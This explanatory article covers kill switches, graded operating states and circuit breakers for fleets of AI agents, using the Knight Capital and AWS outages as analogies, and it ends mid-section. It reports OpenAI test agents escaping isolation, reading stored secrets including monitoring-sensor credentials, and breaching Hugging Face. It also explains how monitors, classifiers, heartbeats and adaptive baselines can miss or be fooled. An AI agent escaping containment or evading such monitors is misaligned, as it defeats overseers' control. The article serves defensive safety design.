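# System-wide kill switches and graded operating states for autonomous AI agents

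## Checking one action and braking the whole system

A system-wide brake restricts or stops many AI agents at once because something has gone wrong with the operation as a whole. An agent here is an AI system that carries out a task by using software tools, for example to send an email, edit a file or pay a bill, with little or no human approval of each step. The agents that one organisation runs together, often copies of the same model, make up its fleet. The more familiar safeguard, the per-action check, tests one proposed action and allows or blocks only that action. A system-wide brake can block an action even when nothing is wrong with that action, and its most severe form, the kill switch, stops all action within its scope.

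The idea of braking a whole system is much older than AI. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt running machines, begins with the red button beside an escalator. It goes back to 1893, when the US Congress required interstate railroads to fit continuous brakes so that the driver could control a train's speed. Stock exchanges use trading halts to suspend everyone's orders after a sharp fall in prices, and armed forces use alert levels to set the readiness of many units with a single command.

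The question became pressing for AI agents in the summer of 2026, after agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*. In August, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations that emergency controls may need to cut agents off from the network and from the infrastructure that runs their models, according to Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch*.

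### How an agent acts

A language model on its own produces only text. To turn it into an agent, developers add software that connects it to files, accounts and tools and determines which actions the agent can take. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* calls this software a harness.

The model and the software around it work in a loop. A developer first gives the model a task and a list of tools, each with a name and a description of the inputs it needs. When the task requires a tool, the model produces a tool call, which is a short structured request that names the tool and fills in the inputs. Ordinary software reads the request, carries out the operation and sends the result back to the model, which uses it to choose the next call. Anthropic's guide *How tool use works* states that the model "never runs anything on its own". The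 loop normally ends when the model replies in plain text without requesting a tool.

In a worked example from Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a developer asks Claude to fix the failing tests in a program. Claude first makes a call to run the tests, and three fail. It makes further calls to read the two relevant files, edit one of them and rerun the tests, which now pass. Claude then reports the fix. A harder task can take dozens of calls, and by default the software doesn't limit their number or cost. Some agents also start other agents to handle parts of a task, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) points out, so the number of agents in a fleet can change while it works.

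### The check on a single action

The model only requests actions and other software carries them out, so a program can intervene between the two steps. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) describes such a program, called a blocking hook, which runs before every tool call while the harness waits for a decision. Programming assistants such as Cursor and Claude Code already have these hooks. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read. The hidden text may lead the model to request a harmful call, but the request still has to pass the hook's check because the hook sits in the harness, outside the model.

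The simplest check applies a fixed rule to the tool and its inputs, such as a payment limit. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a fuller check, in which the program that makes the decision also receives a record of who delegated the task, the value of the action, and where the instruction behind it came from, such as the person in charge or content the agent retrieved. The program can allow the call, refuse it, or send it to a person for review. *Sapien* (2026) has no human reviewer. A language model writes a separate policy for each task before the agent starts, and a refusal goes back to the agent so that it can correct itself and continue.

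A check covers only the calls that pass through it. For some tools, such as web search, Anthropic's servers usually run the operation and return the output to the model before the customer's software receives any response, so a hook in the customer's harness would run too late to stop it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such controls, concludes that where a control is enforced determines which operations it can observe and which effects it can block. Like a per-action check, a system-wide brake needs such a place, called an enforcement point.

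### The brake on the whole system

A brake responds to a condition of the whole operation, such as its total loss or a failed monitor, that makes further action risky for every agent. One of the safety rules proposed in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) covers such a condition. If an AI system works faster than its overseers can detect a problem and intervene, software must slow the system down or hold back its outputs until the oversight catches up. No single action breaks this rule, because a violation depends on how the two speeds compare, and a tool call shows neither speed.

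The distinction between checking one action and braking the whole system is less clear for some newer checks, which consider more than the current call. VIGIL, one of the systems in the access-control survey, tracks the order of an agent's calls and the values passed between them. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) considers a whole fleet. In its central example, fifty purchasing agents react to the same trigger, and each proposes a purchase that its own limits permit. For each purchase, the software adds to a shared ledger an amount that reflects the loss that would remain if the purchase went wrong. It refuses any purchase that would push the total over the organisation's limit. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) makes the most ambitious claim, that governing a whole fleet reduces to evaluating one policy function before each proposed action.

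So a well-supplied check can use much the same information as a brake, but it still restricts far less. When the shared ledger blocks a purchase, only that purchase fails, and all fifty agents can still do everything else, including buy something cheaper that fits under the limit. A brake stops a whole kind of action, or all action, for every agent in its scope, including those that have done nothing unusual.

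A brake also lasts longer than a per-action decision, which covers only one call before the next is checked anew. A brake normally has a latch, a rule that keeps it on until someone deliberately releases it, even if the measurement that tripped it has returned to normal.

A check on each action and a brake on the whole system can use the same mechanism. The easiest way to halt a fleet may be to have the existing hook refuse every call while a central setting reads "halted", and to that extent *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* is right that everything comes down to a test before each action. But a person or another program has to change the setting, based on evidence that may not appear in the next proposed action. Anthropic's agent software includes a modest brake of this sort. An operator can set a maximum cost for a session, which includes spending by sub-agents. According to Anthropic,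 once the total reaches the cap, the software refuses to start new sub-agents and stops any still running in the background. The cap applies only to the cost of running the model in a single session, and doesn't limit what an agent with access to a bank account might spend from it.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom recommend both kinds of control. They call for a central decision on every request an agent makes, and for rules that automatically cut agents' permissions when unexpected behaviour appears.

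### One invoice, with and without a halt

Suppose a company runs 200 copies of one payments agent. Each copy takes six actions a minute, for a total of 1,200, and may pay invoices of up to $5,000. That limit applies to each invoice and doesn't cap the total. If every action were a payment of $5,000, the company would pay out $6 million a minute. The usual figure would be far lower, because many actions only read or compare documents.

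One copy picks up an invoice for $3,200 from a stationery supplier. Its first calls fetch the invoice and the matching purchase order, and the check allows them because they change nothing. The model then proposes a payment, with the supplier's name, the bank account, the amount and the invoice number as inputs. The harness holds this call while the check runs. The check allows the payment because the agent has permission to use the payment tool, the amount is under $5,000, the company has approved the supplier, the account matches the one on file, and the instruction to pay came from the company's task rather than from text inside the invoice. The payment software then sends an instruction to the bank, and the model receives a confirmation and moves on to the next invoice.

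If the invoice had been for $7,400, the check would have refused the payment or passed it to a person, but the other 199 copies would have kept making payments. The model receives a refusal as the result of its tool call. According to Anthropic, Claude then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed.

Now suppose that at 10:00 the company learns that an attacker has taken over the tool that all 200 copies use to look up suppliers' bank details. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes a similar case, in which an attacker compromises a minor tool in a purchasing agent's workflow, inherits the agent's broad privileges and approves payments without setting off an alert. The company halts the fleet. At 10:01 the same $3,200 invoice comes up, and it would still pass every test it would have passed a few minutes earlier. The software refuses the payment anyway.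 It would also refuse a payment of $40, and it refuses every copy, so no other agent can pay the invoice instead. Even if engineers repair the tool at 10:05, the invoice stays unpaid until someone with the authority lifts the halt, so an honest supplier gets paid late even when the halt is justified.

The outcome is different if the agent sent the payment instruction at 9:59. As Gulf News notes of a similar hypothetical payment, stopping an agent may not cancel an instruction it has already sent to another system. The company would have to find out separately whether the bank could still stop the payment.

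### Kill switch, operating state and circuit breaker

Writers on AI safety use several names for brakes, and the names describe different features.

A kill switch stops all action within its scope, which may be one company's fleet of agents or every copy of a model that a provider runs. When the payments company uses one, no agent pays, reads or compares anything until a person releases the switch.

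A graded operating state is the whole system's current level of restriction, which determines what kinds of action any agent may take. The payments company might drop from normal operation to a state where agents still match invoices to orders but a person approves each payment, then to one where agents can only read.

An automatic circuit breaker is a trigger that acts without waiting for a person. Software compares a measurement with a threshold that someone set in advance, and applies the brake when the measurement crosses it. In the payments fleet, the measurement might be the total paid in the past ten minutes, and the breaker might lower the operating state by one level or halt the fleet.

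One system can have all of these, since a circuit breaker can trigger a kill switch and a kill switch can serve as the lowest operating state. An operating state sets a level for everything the organisation runs, but single agents can have graded levels too. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines five, from only observing to acting alone and delegating to others, and keeps them separate from permission for any particular action. An agent may therefore be permitted to take part in a payment but not to complete it alone.

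Vendors use these terms more loosely, especially "kill switch". JetStream Security sells an AI Kill Switch whose main selling point is that it stops one agent and leaves the rest running, as Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents* (2026) reports. A rival product from Salesforce's MuleSoft lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Only the last is a kill switch in the system-wide sense. Most of these products need a person to trigger them, though TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* mentions one from Trust3 AI that can also trigger automatically when an agent's security score falls below a set level. All of these accounts rely on the vendors' own descriptions.

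Perez objects to the term for a different reason. He argues that stopping a system is an institutional practice, and that a law or company that provides only a switch has left most of the work undone. Someone must also decide who may use the switch, what evidence justifies using it and whose knowledge counts in the decision. He gives the example of a man who fell on an escalator at a Massachusetts station in February 2026 and whose shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, and he died ten days later.

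## Why some dangers cannot be seen one action at a time

At the payments company, the danger came from a compromised lookup tool, which the check on each invoice couldn't detect. An operation can become dangerous in several other ways while each action still looks harmless. Small amounts can add up past a limit, and one cause can make every agent err in the same direction. The data or the monitor that approvals rely on can fail. Agents can also mislead one another, and changes in the outside world can make a previously sound rule harmful.

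### Small amounts that add up

A check that receives only the current payment can't count the others, so it returns the same result for the first payment of the day and the ten-thousandth. A well-documented case comes from stock trading, where software sent orders without human approval of each one long before AI agents existed.

In 2012, Knight Capital's trading made up about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its SMARS program filled each customer's "parent" order by sending smaller "child" orders to exchanges and other trading venues until it had bought or sold the full amount. On 1 August, SMARS kept sending child orders for customer orders it had already filled. The US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated, and its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the failure back nine years.

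In 2003 Knight stopped using an old function of SMARS called Power Peg, but left the code on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter that added up the shares traded and stopped the child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and didn't retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop sending child orders when the parent order was complete. The defect did no harm for seven years because nothing activated the function.

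Then the New York Stock Exchange announced a new programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August 2012. Knight wrote new code to take part and intended it to replace Power Peg. To activate it, Knight reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order, that had once activated Power Peg. From 27 July its staff installed the new code in stages, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to review the work, and nobody noticed that the eighth server still had Power Peg and lacked the new code.

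The first warnings came before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. From about 8:01, an internal system sent a group of Knight's staff 97 emails that referred to SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, staff generally didn't review them, and nobody acted on them before trading began.

Once it did, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which sent child orders in rapid sequence without stopping. Another part of Knight's software registered that the parent orders were complete, but this information never reached SMARS.

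Senior staff saw a large volume of positions building up at the opening in the 33 Account, an internal account that held trades Knight's systems couldn't match to a customer's unfilled order. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account's gross position, which adds holdings and short sales together instead of letting them cancel. But no software connected this limit to order entry, so SMARS kept sending orders. Knight's main risk monitor, PMON, tracked positions only after trades had happened. It sent no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits, so a person watching the screen had to know a limit to recognise that the firm had passed it. That morning's volume also made PMON's figures late and inaccurate. The 33 Account mixed positions from several sources, which made it harder for staff to work out where the new ones came from.

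Knight had no supervisory procedure for such an incident and relied mainly on its technology team to find the fault while trading continued. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers still had Power Peg, so additional customer orders triggered the same fault there.

In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders led to millions of child orders and more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it didn't own and would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had also agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, without admitting or denying the findings.

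The average trade was for about 100 shares, which is small for a broker that handled a tenth of the market. Knight had a control that limited how far an individual order's price could stray from the best price in the market, but it didn't apply to the 212 orders because they had arrived before the opening. Even if it had applied, it checked prices, and the fault was in the number of orders. The fault was visible in the totals, because SMARS was sending out far more orders than customers had placed and the unwanted positions grew to more than 3,000 times the $2 million limit. The SEC criticised Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. Knight already had an automatic stop for certain strategies of a single trading group, but it had none for the firm as a whole.

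### One cause behind many errors

The AI agents in a fleet may all use the same model, instructions and data feed. A flaw in any of these affects every agent, so the fleet's total error can be large even when each agent's error is small.

Suppose a fleet has n copies, and each makes errors that are sometimes too high and sometimes too low and average zero over time. Let s be the standard deviation of one copy's daily error, a measure of its typical size. Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two copies, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. The variance of the total, which is the square of its standard deviation, equals the sum of the copies' own variances plus a covariance for each ordered pair of copies. There are n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs², so:

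variance of the total = ns² + n(n − 1)rs² = s² × n(1 + (n − 1)r)

standard deviation of the total = s × √(n(1 + (n − 1)r))

If s is $1,000 a day for each of the 200 payments agents and their errors are independent, the standard deviation of the total error is $1,000 × √200, or about $14,000. That is only about 14 times the figure for one agent, because overpayments and underpayments mostly cancel. If r is 0.3, the standard deviation rises to $1,000 × √(200 × 60.7), or about $110,000. An auditor examining any single agent would find the same typical error of $1,000 in both cases.

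The extra error comes from the part of each copy's error that all copies share. At a correlation of 0.3, this shared part has a standard deviation of about $548, and the part unique to each copy has one of about $837. Across the fleet, the unique parts largely cancel, leaving a standard deviation of about $12,000. The shared parts can't cancel, so they add up to 200 × $548, or nearly $110,000. Adding copies doesn't help. With 400 agents, the standard deviation of the total grows to $20,000 if errors are independent and doubles to about $220,000 if their correlation is 0.3.

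The size of r for real agents is uncertain, because the available studies compare different models answering the same questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined multiple-choice answers on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, two models that both erred chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. On the other, with 349 models and usually more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

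In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared probability estimates from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The errors of any two models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites as typical for human forecasters. Part of the 0.77 comes from the method, which measures each error against the same outcome. An event that surprises everyone therefore pushes all the errors in the same direction, even if the forecasters worked independently. The models are also several generations old.

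Neither study gives a value of r for the payments fleet, so the 0.3 is only an illustration. Copies of one model probably share more flaws than models from different companies do, but the copies work on different invoices, and a flaw that appears only with certain invoices won't affect all of them on the same day. But even a correlation of 0.01 would raise the fleet's figure from about $14,000 to about $24,000, and Spiro's 0.77 would raise it to about $176,000.

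The formula can also make a fleet look safer than it is, because a standard deviation is a poor guide to rare events. Suppose the copies err independently, except that on one day in a thousand a corrupt supplier file makes every copy overpay by $5,000, costing the fleet about $1 million. The correlation between their errors would be about 0.02 over a very long record, and a record of a few months would probably contain no such day.

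A second model that checks the first may share its errors. When Kim and colleagues had some models mark the answers of others, the marking models tended to accept wrong answers that matched their own mistakes, so they overrated less accurate models, especially those from their own company. The controls around an agent can also fail from a common cause. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* models a generic AI laboratory from public documents. In this laboratory, one set of policies fixes the agent's instructions, access limits, human review rules and alert thresholds. According to the paper, if managers gradually loosen those policies to get more work done, all these safeguards weaken together.

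Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each employer uses a model to rank applicants and interviews the top quarter. If 20 employers ranked people independently and at random, about one applicant in 300 would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about one in five got no interviews. A person reviewing a single rejection could find nothing unusual in it, since every employer rejects three-quarters of its applicants.

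### Approvals that rest on a false premise

A per-action check assumes some information is true, such as a supplier's account number, the current price or a monitor's report that all is well. If that information is wrong, every approval that depends on it is unreliable, even if the check applies its rules correctly.

Knight had an example of this ten months before its collapse. In October 2011 it used test data for a weekend disaster recovery exercise, and on Monday morning one trading desk was still generating price quotes from that data. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Among other narrow changes, it added a check of the test data to a recovery checklist. But according to the SEC, it had no way to test whether its systems were relying on stale data.

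Information can also go out of date between the check and the action. *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), published by Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes a case from the night of 19 October 2025. AWS ran three copies of a program that updates the internet addresses of its DynamoDB database. Before installing a new list of addresses, each copy checked once that the list was newer than the one in place. That night one copy ran into long delays, and a second copy installed a much newer list in the meantime. The slow copy had already passed its check, so it replaced the newer list with its old one.

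A faulty monitor can undermine approvals in the same way. Later in the same outage, AWS put new servers into service before their network settings had arrived. Automatic health checks failed on healthy equipment, so other software removed working capacity. Engineers had to switch off the automatic removal at 9:36 a.m. Those false alarms attracted attention, but a monitor that has stopped working may send no alarms, just as a working one would if the fleet had no problems.

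A monitor for AI agents may work but report risks too late. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* models a laboratory on public descriptions by Anthropic and OpenAI, in which monitoring takes place after an agent's session has ended, so a code change may take effect before it receives a risk score. The paper also identifies a weakness that arises when a laboratory replaces the model behind its agents. The new model may immediately behave differently from the old one, while the alert thresholds are still set for the old one. Every approval that relies on those thresholds then becomes doubtful.

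### Agents that influence one another

An old list of addresses might have done little damage at AWS if the copies hadn't interfered with each other. After installing its own list, the faster copy began a routine clean-up that deletes lists many generations older than the one it has just installed. The slow copy had just put such a list into use, so the clean-up deleted it, and at 11:48 p.m. all the addresses for the database's Northern Virginia service disappeared. Each copy had followed its rules. AWS had deployed several copies so that the system could survive the failure of one, but none of them could repair this fault. Engineers had to restore the addresses by hand, which they did by 2:25 a.m.

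The recovery then caused a different kind of interference. The software that manages AWS's physical servers has to keep renewing a lease on each of them, and many leases had lapsed during the outage. When the database returned, the software tried to renew them all. There were so many that attempts timed out, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. No single retry was a mistake, but together they stopped the software from making progress. At 4:14 a.m. engineers began to restrict incoming work and restart some of the machines, and by 5:28 a.m. all the leases were back. The restriction, a system-wide brake, also turned away customers' valid requests to start new servers.

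These were ordinary programs with fixed rules. AI agents can also influence one another through what they write. In the laboratory model, an agent's code changes and its explanations of them become part of what agents read before their next task. Over months, the tests and documentation come to reflect the agents' judgement. A systematic error can then spread into the tests meant to catch it. Human reviewers assess one change at a time and may never see one that looks wrong. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* presents this as a possibility for laboratories to test against their own records, not as something already observed.

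### A change in the outside world

Even when the data are accurate and the agents are working well, an action that was safe in the morning may be dangerous by the afternoon. In *Safety-III* (2026), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses the example of firing a gun. Firing it away from oneself is safe in an empty desert but not in a crowded shopping mall, though the gun works equally well in both places. She makes the same point about hospitals, where a procedure that works in normal times can cause harm in a pandemic.

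*Engineering a Safer World* describes the unusual conditions on the day the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized at Zeebrugge in Belgium. The ferry wasn't on its normal route, and the loading ramp at Zeebrugge didn't suit its decks. A high spring tide made the mismatch worse, so the crew filled the forward ballast tanks to lower the bow. To keep to the schedule, the first officer returned to the wheelhouse before departure instead of staying to make sure the doors had closed. Filling the tanks and returning early were both common practices, but together they were dangerous on a ship that left port with its bow doors open.

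Suppose a government bans payments to a country where forty of the payments company's suppliers have their bank accounts. After the ban, their invoices still match their purchase orders and the account numbers are still correct, so until someone changes its rules, the check will keep approving payments that are now illegal.

The outdated rule could also be called a false premise, but the difference matters for detection. The company can test its own data feeds and monitors for faults, but those tests would find none here because the change comes from outside. A large enough fleet can even cause such a change. On the morning of Knight's failure, its trades made up more than half the volume in 37 stocks whose prices moved by more than 10%. Other investors then traded at prices that Knight's errors had helped to set.

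### Safety as a property of the whole

Some of these dangers begin with a broken part, such as the server that Knight's technician missed. Others arise while every part does what its designers specified, and Leveson has built a general theory of accidents around them. *Engineering a Safer World* distinguishes reliability from safety, which engineers often treat as the same thing, although a system can have either without the other. Reliability is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over a given time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses.

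The loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, shows how reliable parts can make an unsafe system. As the craft descended, its landing legs unfolded and produced brief false signals. Engineers knew these signals were normal, but the software treated them as a landing, as its requirements specified, and shut down the engines too early, so the craft crashed. The legs and the software would each have passed a test against their own specifications, because the error lay in how the two worked together. A system can also be safe with unreliable parts, if its designers make sure that a failed part can't create a hazard.

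Leveson concludes from cases like these that "safety is a system property, not a component property", as quoted in *System safety engineering* (2014), an essay on her book. She therefore argues that organisations must control safety at the level of the system. For a fleet of agents, a rule about one payment is a requirement on a component. A company can enforce that rule on every payment and still not know whether the payments are safe together.

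Leveson's argument offers only limited support for a system-wide brake. She wants organisations to control both individual components and the interactions between them, but she doesn't claim that a brake is the right control for a whole system. *Safety-III* recommends first removing the hazard from the design, then making it less frequent, and limiting the damage only as a last resort. Knight could have deleted Power Peg in 2003, and the SEC thought that a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the failure. Either would have been cheaper than a halt. The case for a brake rests on the hazards that designers don't foresee or can't remove. The accidents Leveson describes prove that such hazards exist, but they can't show how common they are.

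### A check that also reads running totals

A sceptic could accept Leveson's argument and still see no need for a separate brake if the check on each action can read the fleet's running totals, as it can with the shared ledger in *The Irreversibility Budget*.

The sceptic is right about sums that pass a limit, as in Knight's case. Its unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so the software that sent the orders would have stopped sending them almost at once if it had enforced the $2 million limit.

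However, the limit has to apply to the right total. Knight's purchases and short sales nearly cancelled out, so a limit on the net position would have measured about $350 million instead of $6.65 billion. The total must also include actions that have begun but not finished, which the position limits for Knight's trading groups did not do. Suppose the payments company sets a daily limit of $1 million and has already paid $960,000. If all 200 copies read that figure at once and each pays $5,000, the total reaches $1.96 million. To prevent this, the check has to reserve each amount against the limit before allowing the payment.

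A running total gives only partial protection against shared causes. It limits how much money the fleet can lose to a corrupt supplier file, but the agents keep making the same error until they reach the limit, and the refusal they get then doesn't reveal the cause. Harm that the total doesn't measure can continue indefinitely. In the simulated job market, every employer interviewed exactly a quarter of its applicants, so each employer's totals looked normal even though a fifth of the applicants got no interviews at all.

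When a premise has failed, the running total may be part of the problem, because it can itself be late or wrong. PMON kept a kind of running total for Knight, and it fell behind when the firm needed it most. When agents interfere with one another, a running total can reveal some cases but not others. A count of retries would have revealed the jam in AWS's server leases, but the earlier loss of the database addresses took only one overwrite and one deletion, too few for any count to look unusual. A running total doesn't reveal a new law either, since the company may be paying the same amounts at the same pace as the day before.

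The sceptic can answer by giving the check more information, such as the age of each data source, a regular signal from every monitor, and notice of changes in the law. Each would help, but a check that refuses every payment from every agent is already acting as a system-wide brake, and it covers only the conditions that someone thought to include. At Knight, senior staff could see the positions mounting from the opening of the market while no automatic control responded. The SEC concluded that the firm's technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

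## What a brake measures and when it trips

Guidance on when to disconnect a system must specify what to measure and the value at which to act. *Risk Management*, the documentation of a small automated share-trading program, specifies both. The program stops trading until the next day if it loses 3% of the portfolio in one day, and halts if the account falls 10% below its highest value. It makes at most 50 trades a day and pauses when its price data are more than five minutes old. Trading also stops if the operator doesn't check in every 48 hours. One developer chose these thresholds and no evidence supports them, but the measurements include most of the signals a brake for AI agents could use.

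### Losses, rates and refusals

A limit on total loss catches small losses that add up, whatever their cause. Its main weakness is that losses are often discovered late. If the payments company pays a fraudster, its books show an ordinary payment until the real supplier complains. The company knows its total spending at once, but that total includes honest payments, so a spending limit has to be higher than the total for the busiest normal day. A daily limit also resets each morning. The trading program could lose 2.9% every day without reaching its daily limit, though the 10% limit would stop it on the fourth day.

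The rate of actions can reveal a runaway loop, or agents that keep setting one another off, before any loss appears. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), a paper on economies of interacting agents, proposes brakes that respond to a rapid rise in transactions between agents. OpenAI had a crude signal of this kind a week before agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. On 4 July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), heavy agent activity knocked out Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software packages. The security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and the evaluations resumed. The people leading the response could tell from the volume that something was wrong, but they didn't know that agents had been using the service as a message board. A rate can also rise for a good reason, such as month-end invoices, and one large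 fraudulent payment barely changes it.

A rising share of refused actions may mean that an agent is trying to get around a limit. Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code counts refusals in its auto mode, where a classifier decides, instead of the user, whether to allow an action. Anthropic has announced this mode as the default on four subscription plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). According to *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a page on a personal website, Claude Code goes back to asking the user if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that manage servers, proposes a similar breaker that also trips when an agent repeatedly fails to repair the same object.

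Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports that in Anthropic's own tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of real traffic and missed 17% of "overeager" actions, which went beyond what the user wanted. If its errors were independent, three blocks in a row would look like an excellent trigger, because the classifier would block three harmless actions in a row about six times in 100 million and three overeager ones 57% of the time. The errors probably aren't independent, though, since a classifier that wrongly blocks an action is likely to block it again when the agent retries. An agent can also do harm without a single refusal if the classifier doesn't recognise what the agent is doing, so the refusal share adds little protection against dangers that a per-action check can't detect.

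### Old data and silent monitors

Checking the age of the data can reveal that many approvals rest on outdated information, but a recent timestamp is misleading when the data are false. The payments company's compromised lookup tool, for example, would return an attacker's account numbers stamped with the current time. Comparing two independent records can catch some of these errors. The trading program compares its own list of holdings with the broker's every five minutes and raises an alert if they differ by more than 1%.

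A dead-man switch trips when a monitor's regular message, often called a heartbeat, fails to arrive. Because a working monitor sends heartbeats even when it has nothing to report, the brake can treat silence as a fault. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) applies the same principle to the brake itself and recommends disconnection as the default if the mechanism is compromised. However, a broken network link between a healthy monitor and the brake also halts a healthy fleet. Waiting for several missed heartbeats avoids some false trips but leaves the fleet unwatched for longer. With one heartbeat every ten seconds and a trip after three missed ones, the payments fleet could take about 600 actions before the brake trips.

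A heartbeat shows only that something is still sending it. The monitor may be running but unable to recognise danger, so a better test is to feed it a known bad case and check that it raises an alarm. OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists such automated probes among its planned improvements. An agent might also forge the heartbeat. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents read 956 stored secrets during the incident, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. It doesn't report that any agent used those credentials to imitate a sensor.

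### Agents that suddenly act alike

The 200 payments agents are working on different invoices at any moment, so if most of them start retrying the same call or paying the same new account, they probably share a fault. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) gives the example of a bad update to the model behind a fleet of coding agents, which worsens every agent's judgement at once. A sudden rise in similarity might reveal such an update, but it could also occur because a bank is offline or a tax rule has changed. A flaw that the agents have shared since their first day would not cause a rise.

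The last problem, choosing a baseline, affects every signal that a brake compares with past behaviour. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated five agents that learned changing facts by questioning one another. Their monitor tracked the agents' answers to a set of questions and raised an alarm when the pattern moved outside its usual range. With a fixed baseline, it raised repeated false alarms as the agents learned. Calculating the baseline from the latest 200 rounds instead removed most of them.

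Helm and colleagues then made one agent start giving a planted phrase in up to 75% of its replies. When the agent reached that level within 10 rounds, the monitor with the moving baseline raised clear alarms. When it took 800 rounds, the baseline moved along with the agent and the monitor largely missed the change, although the other agents' accuracy fell and stayed lower. They also prove that a slow enough change can evade any adaptive baseline of the kind they study, and they conjecture that any monitor must trade off false alarms about learning against missing slow changes.

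### One alert that is enough

Some events justify tripping the brake without a running total. For example, a company can plant a fake credential that no task requires and treat any attempt to use it as an emergency. OpenAI is adding deception-based tripwires to its research systems. Its most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, now page staff at any hour. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

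The rule puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to continue, which reverses what happened on 27 June. That day a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to agents using the message board to move through the network. Axios reports that on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it made that estimate after studying the incident in detail.

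A legitimate security scan may set off a tripwire by touching its fake credential, and the tripwire will miss an agent that does its damage by another route.

### Acting too fast or outside the tested range

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, published in June 2026, derives two more conditions that a brake should measure. It applies three established safety methods to its model of an AI laboratory with coding agents. STECA is used to check companies' published safety frameworks, treated as a design document, for missing responsibilities and feedback. STPA starts from the losses a company wants to avoid, identifies the states that could lead to them, and turns each state into requirements. It also covers how a command can do harm, for example when an order to kill an agent comes too late or while the agent is working normally. FRAM is used to find accidents that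 could arise from ordinary variation in how people and software work, without any part failing.

The two requirements come from the STPA analysis, which lists eight hazardous states. One requirement is that software slow down agents that act faster than their overseers can follow, or hold back their outputs. According to public descriptions cited in the paper, human review begins after about 30 minutes, and the payments fleet would take 36,000 actions in that time. The company could slow the whole fleet, or it could let the agents prepare payments at full speed and hold each one for half an hour before releasing it.

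The other requirement applies when a task falls outside the range for which the company has validated its system. The system must detect this and either halt the task or enter a degraded mode with closer oversight. It stays there until someone reassigns the task or validates the system for the wider range. If the payments company had tested its agents only on invoices in dollars, a batch in yen would trigger this requirement.

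The researchers derived both requirements from their model and have not tested them. They state that they have not confirmed that the hazards occur in practice, and that other analysts could produce a different list. The paper gives no threshold for either condition, and both are hard to measure. For example, an unfamiliar currency is easy to detect, but a new kind of fraud may look like familiar work.

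OpenAI acted on similar reasoning in the summer of 2026. It paused some training of its latest models for two weeks while it secured its research systems and extended its monitoring. Managers made that decision, so the pause isn't evidence that an automatic version would work.

### A fixed threshold and a cumulative sum

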